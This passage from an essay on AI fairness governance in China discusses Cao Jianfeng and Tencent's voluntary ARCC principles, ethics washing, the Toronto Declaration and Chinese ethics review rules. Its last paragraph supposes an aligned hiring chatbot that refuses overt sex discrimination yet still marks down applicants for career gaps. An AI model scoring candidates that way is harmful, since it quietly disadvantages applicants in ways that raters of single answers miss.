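Shen's strongest technical point is that a model that keeps learning soon differs from the version that was disclosed. This applies less to credit and hiring models, which usually learn from labelled past cases and stay fixed between updates. Shen accepts that engineers have more control over learning from labelled cases. Shen does not cite Cao, and Cao is not known to have replied.

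Xu and Cheng also want to move beyond transparency towards "algorithm literacy" (算法素养), fair procedures and accountability. Literacy would help a traveller who suspects that an app is overcharging her, because she can compare prices on a second phone. It would be less help to a job applicant who suspects sex discrimination, because she can't apply again as a man and compare the results.

### Principles without penalties

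A more basic objection to ARCC is that nobody has to follow it. When the news site TechNode reprinted Si's article, it asked in a closing note whether such talk was just "ethics washing". In Hardt and colleagues' simulation, equality of opportunity reduced a lender's profit. A company with only principles to follow could run the same calculation, decide that the loss was too high and keep its old model without any outsider knowing.

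Si largely concedes the point. His article describes a range of rules, from social conventions, morals and self-regulation (where he puts ARCC) through standards and regulations to criminal and international law. He expected new laws for AI, and wanted companies to be required to tell customers about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. The institute's web version likewise calls ethics "just the beginning". This is a reasonable answer if the laws follow, but it is Si's, and there is no confirmation that Cao gave the same one.

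The *Toronto Declaration*, which Amnesty International and Access Now launched in 2018, is at the other end of that range. Its signatories argue that international human rights law already requires states to protect people from discrimination, and that any ethical framework for machine learning should rest on that law. If a domestic court will enforce this duty, it helps an applicant more than a company's promise does. Gu and Guo find that efforts by government, companies and society, including ethical principles, are limited in breadth, depth and durability. They want the state to coordinate companies and community groups, each of which would keep a share of the work.

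Chinese law now requires some of what ARCC left voluntary. The revised Science and Technology Progress Law, passed in December 2021, makes companies and universities responsible for ethical reviews of their research. Trial rules in force since December 2023 require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up review committees. These committees can stop a project, but their members may well work for the company whose project they are reviewing. Tencent's current principles for responsible AI still rely on the company's "robust internal governance".

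### Fairness in the later work

Cao's later work probably treats fairness as one risk among several. His Berggruen Institute profile, *Jianfeng Cao*, lists his main research areas as AI safety and governance, technology ethics, intellectual property and cyber law, and does not mention discrimination separately. In 2023 he published 《迈向可信AI：ChatGPT类生成式人工智能的治理挑战及应对》 ("Towards trustworthy AI: governance challenges of ChatGPT-type generative AI and responses to them"). Trustworthiness usually includes safety, privacy and reliability as well as fairness, but it is unclear from the title how much of the article concerns discrimination.

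The collective reports are weaker evidence of his own views. Tencent Research Institute's 2022 report on explainable AI, announced without a named author, is about making AI decisions easier to understand, which would help people who want to challenge them. According to ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), the institute wrote the large-model report with partners at Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities and two other Tencent teams. A World Internet Conference report on responsible generative AI lists Cao as one of three participants from Tencent. A report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published by Fudan University in July 2026, appears to list him as an expert adviser outside the writing group. These credits show that he has moved towards general-purpose AI along with the rest of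 his field, but they don't establish that he wrote any of the passages on fairness.

The move to value alignment changes what a remedy for discrimination looks like. Value alignment means training an AI system to follow human values, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. Discrimination is usually one of many reasons for doing this, along with privacy, false information, misuse and loss of human control. Alignment training can teach a chatbot to refuse when a recruiter tells it to reject women. It is less certain to stop the chatbot from marking down applicants for career gaps, because each low score would look reasonable to a person rating one answer at a time. A company using an aligned model to hire people would still need to compare the model's results by group, as An and colleagues did.
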